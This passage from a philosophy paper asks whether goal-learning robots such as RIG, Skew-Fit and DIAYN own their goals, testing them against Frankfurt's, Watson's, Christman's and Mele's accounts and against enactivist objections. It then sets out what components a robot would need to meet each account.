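RIG's policy receives one latent goal at a time. The program draws these goals from a Gaussian that summarises the whole space, but the policy never receives the Gaussian's mean or variance. Engineers can decode a thousand random goals and notice that hardly any show the puck near the left edge, whereas the robot has no component that does this.

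Skew-Fit comes a little closer, because it estimates how common each recorded state is compared with the others. DIAYN's discriminator compares a state with all 50 skills at once. Both relate a single state to a larger set, but neither system has a component that takes the whole set as input.

None of the three systems has a separate standard for assessing its goals. RIG evaluates its encoder by the VAE's loss and its actions by latent distance. Skew-Fit adds a preference for rare states, but this preference is part of the method that produces the goal distribution, so it can't be an independent check on that distribution.

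DIAYN judges skills only by how recognisable they are, so it can favour a harmful one. Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills. One throws the robot against a wall, and the discriminator identifies it with a probability of 0.99, so it earns ln 0.99 + ln 4 = 1.38 per step. Another is a gentle walk that the discriminator identifies with a probability of 0.70, so it earns 1.03. A second network that predicted damage to the robot could reverse this ranking. COLLIE's labels can do something similar, but then a person makes the judgement and the program adds it to the reward.

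Each system changes its goals during training, but none does so because it has judged the old ones inadequate. RIG retrains its encoder on a schedule, and Skew-Fit shifts practice towards rare states by a fixed formula. Ordinary DIAYN keeps its skill prior fixed, so the agent can't drop a skill. In the version with a learned prior, some skills almost disappear, but only because the discriminator has trouble recognising them. Similarly, when a wanton's desires conflict, the stronger one wins and he has no view about which should.

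The systems can't decline a goal either. The Skew-Fit robot matched the arm to the picture and left the puck alone, but the latent reward reinforced this behaviour, so it isn't evidence that the robot refused half its task. The robot also kept practising with the same kind of goal.

Christman's first condition is awkward to apply here. None of these robots resisted the formation of its goals, but the condition is informative only for something that could have reflected and objected, and these robots could not. Asking what RIG would have done if it could reflect means asking about a different system, and the answer depends on how we imagine that system.

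Mele's condition is even easier to satisfy by accident. It rules out histories in which manipulators erase an agent's earlier values, and RIG had none to erase. A thermostat satisfies it for the same reason. Unlike Athena, RIG's robot can't shed values.

At best, then, the three systems are wantons, and only if their goals count as desires. Frankfurt also counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, so a small child who keeps building a tower after her tutor leaves might not own that goal in his sense. Sigaud and colleagues probably meant something weaker when they wrote of children taking ownership of goals. Persistence alone would be too weak, though, because RIG also keeps practising after its designers leave.

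### Self-maintenance and goals imposed from outside

Some sceptics think that better assessment methods would not help, because an artificial agent's standards always come from outside it. Jaeger (2023) argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, a property called *autopoiesis*, whereas an algorithm's target function comes from an external agent. Kiverstein and colleagues (2022), in *The FEP and Artificial Agency*, treat this as an engineering problem of how to build agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals.

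The starting point is Froese and Ziemke (2009), who draw on enactivism, an approach to the mind that begins with how living things sustain themselves. *Enactive artificial intelligence* sets two requirements for artificial agents. The first is *constitutive autonomy*, which means that a system continually produces and maintains the organisation that makes it a distinct thing. The second is *adaptivity*, which means that the system regulates its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of what it can survive.

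The argument from self-maintenance can be set out as follows:

1. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure matters to the system itself.
2. Success or failure matters to a system only if the system has to act to keep itself in existence.
3. Current robots do not have to do this, because people build, power and repair them.
4. Therefore, the goals of current robots are not their own.

A bacterium that fails to find food eventually breaks down. If the puck robot misses its target, it receives a lower reward, which changes some weights, but the metal arm is unaffected. Failure doesn't harm a DIAYN agent either, even though DIAYN's objective rewards the agent for its own influence on what happens and includes no outside task. A simulated hopper with 50 identical skills is in no danger, and if it falls over, the program starts a new episode with the robot upright. The benchmark's "survival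 bonus" for the ant is also just a number that the designers add to the score.

Giving the robot a battery it must recharge would not satisfy Froese and Ziemke's first requirement. The robot would have to regulate one variable that its designers had chosen, but it would not produce or maintain its own body.

By this argument, whether an agent owns its goals depends on much more than the goal space. Two robots could have the same encoder, goals and policy, yet one could own its goals while the other didn't, because only the first had a self-maintaining body. Whether the goals were learned doesn't matter either, since a bacterium that inherited all its goals could pass, while a robot without such a body would fail even if it had learned all of its goals.

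Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, give a different reason for scepticism. They argue that nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance, so algorithms can't handle them, and only organisms can exploit new ones. A child might use a puck as a doorstop or as a doll's plate. RIG can represent the puck by the door, but not the goal of keeping the door open in a draught, since a still picture doesn't show whether the door would stay open.

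The forum post *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, whose author claims almost no technical knowledge of AI, fairly objects that learning systems don't need a predefined list of uses. Nobody listed DIAYN's backflip in advance, although the designers had fixed the range of possible skills. So "no algorithm can find the uses" doesn't follow from "nobody can list them" without another premise. Even if the conclusion is true, it concerns how inventive an agent can be, not whether its goals are its own, since a person who never thinks of a new use for anything can still own her goals.

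### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that ownership comes in degrees. Watson concludes that only God, as traditionally conceived, would be a free agent without qualification, and that human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less". Frankfurt also allows that adults can be more or less wanton. A robot that could reject some of its goals for a reason might therefore own its goals to a small degree, even if people had supplied most of its standards. This reply applies better to future systems than to RIG, which cannot assess its goals in any way that would count as even partial ownership.

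Ownership also probably doesn't require self-maintenance. Suppose a patient depends on machines for her breathing and circulation, and her only remaining project is to finish a novel. The novel seems to be her goal as much as it ever was. An enactivist could answer that her cells still maintain themselves, so she remains a living system. But her reasons for writing the book seem to explain better why the project is hers, and she would have the same reasons if machines took over more of her bodily functions. The bacterium is the opposite case, since it maintains itself but has no opinion about its goals.

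The two sides may partly be using "own" differently. For enactivists, a goal is a system's own if the outcome matters to the system. For Frankfurt and Christman, it depends on whether the agent accepts the goal or would accept it on reflection. An agent could meet one standard without meeting the other. But a sceptic could argue that reflection cannot make a goal the agent's own if nothing is at stake for the agent, and none of the three endorsement accounts fully resolves this objection.

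Some recent work leaves room for agents that are not alive. In *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), Tomczyk argues that an autonomous system doesn't have to be biologically alive, because adaptive agency could arise from other processes. She still expects such a system to function just like an organism, and she leaves the question of wholly artificial systems for separate treatment. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen imagines an autonomous agent called Artemis, who makes fairly accurate and coherent value judgements, responds to them appropriately and can find out relevant facts about her world. He also stipulates that she has the right kind of history, free of the sort of manipulation that Christman and Mele worry about. These conditions concern what an agent can do and how it came to be, so an artificial agent might in principle meet them.

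A richer learner than RIG may already have some of the necessary parts. Cloos and colleagues put language-model agents on a simulated island, where the agents kept notes about their activities. Such an agent could list its goals and criticise them. But training on human writing could also produce a convincing endorsement that has no effect on what the agent does. Even if the endorsement did affect its behaviour, the same training might have instilled both the goals and the approval of them, as in *Brave New World*.

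### What a system would have to add

The table shows what engineers could add to the puck robot to meet each account's standard, and what would count as evidence that the addition worked.

| Account | Possible addition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | A component that takes the robot's goals as input and can favour or oppose each one | The robot stops practising a goal it opposes, even if that goal earns a high reward |
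| Watson | A standard of worth that is separate from the VAE's loss and the latent reward | The standard ranks some goals differently from the reward, and the robot follows the standard |
| Christman | A record of how the goal space formed, and the ability to assess it | The robot keeps or rejects goals after examining how it acquired them |
| Mele | The ability to drop goals and standards | The robot can drop them, and its training records show no sudden replacement of earlier values |
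| Froese and Ziemke | A body that produces and maintains itself | The robot breaks down if it fails to regulate its dealings with its surroundings |

In a simple version of the first two additions, the robot could decode 1,000 random goals and find that only 8 show the puck in the leftmost fifth of the table, where an even spread would put about 200. A second component would rate this gap as serious, send the arm to the left and retrain the encoder on the new pictures. The robot would then have represented, assessed and revised its goal space.

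The robot would not yet have done much to make the goal its own, because its designers would have decided that gaps are bad. Watson's objection to Frankfurt applies here too, since a second component that the robot can't question is no more the robot's own than the first. But requiring the robot to choose its first standard from nothing would be unreasonable, because people can't do that either. Watson points out that a person can reject some of her ends only from the standpoint of her other ends. A fairer requirement is that the robot can use some of its standards to revise the rest, including the one about gaps. This is a limited version of Athena's ability to shed her values.

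Experimenters could check whether the assessment makes a difference by reversing the second component's verdict while keeping everything else the same. If the robot goes on practising as before, the verdict had no effect on its practice. They could also test Christman's condition more directly than anyone can with a person. They could copy the robot as it was before its goals formed, show each copy how training would shape those goals, vary the irrelevant details, and see how often the copies object. This would reduce the problem of accidents, though only for a robot that could understand what it was shown. Checking Mele's condition requires the training records, because a robot with overwritten values could behave exactly like one that had acquired the same values gradually.

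Learning the goal space provides none of these abilities. A robot that could assess its four hand-written goals and refuse one could own them more fully than RIG owns its thousands of learned goals. Learning may still help a little with revision, because new pictures can change the encoder without anyone rewriting a list. It also gives the robot goals that no engineer thought to write down. But a learned space can be harder to assess. If one latent number encodes the positions of both the arm and the puck, a component designed to reject goals about the arm would first have to identify them.
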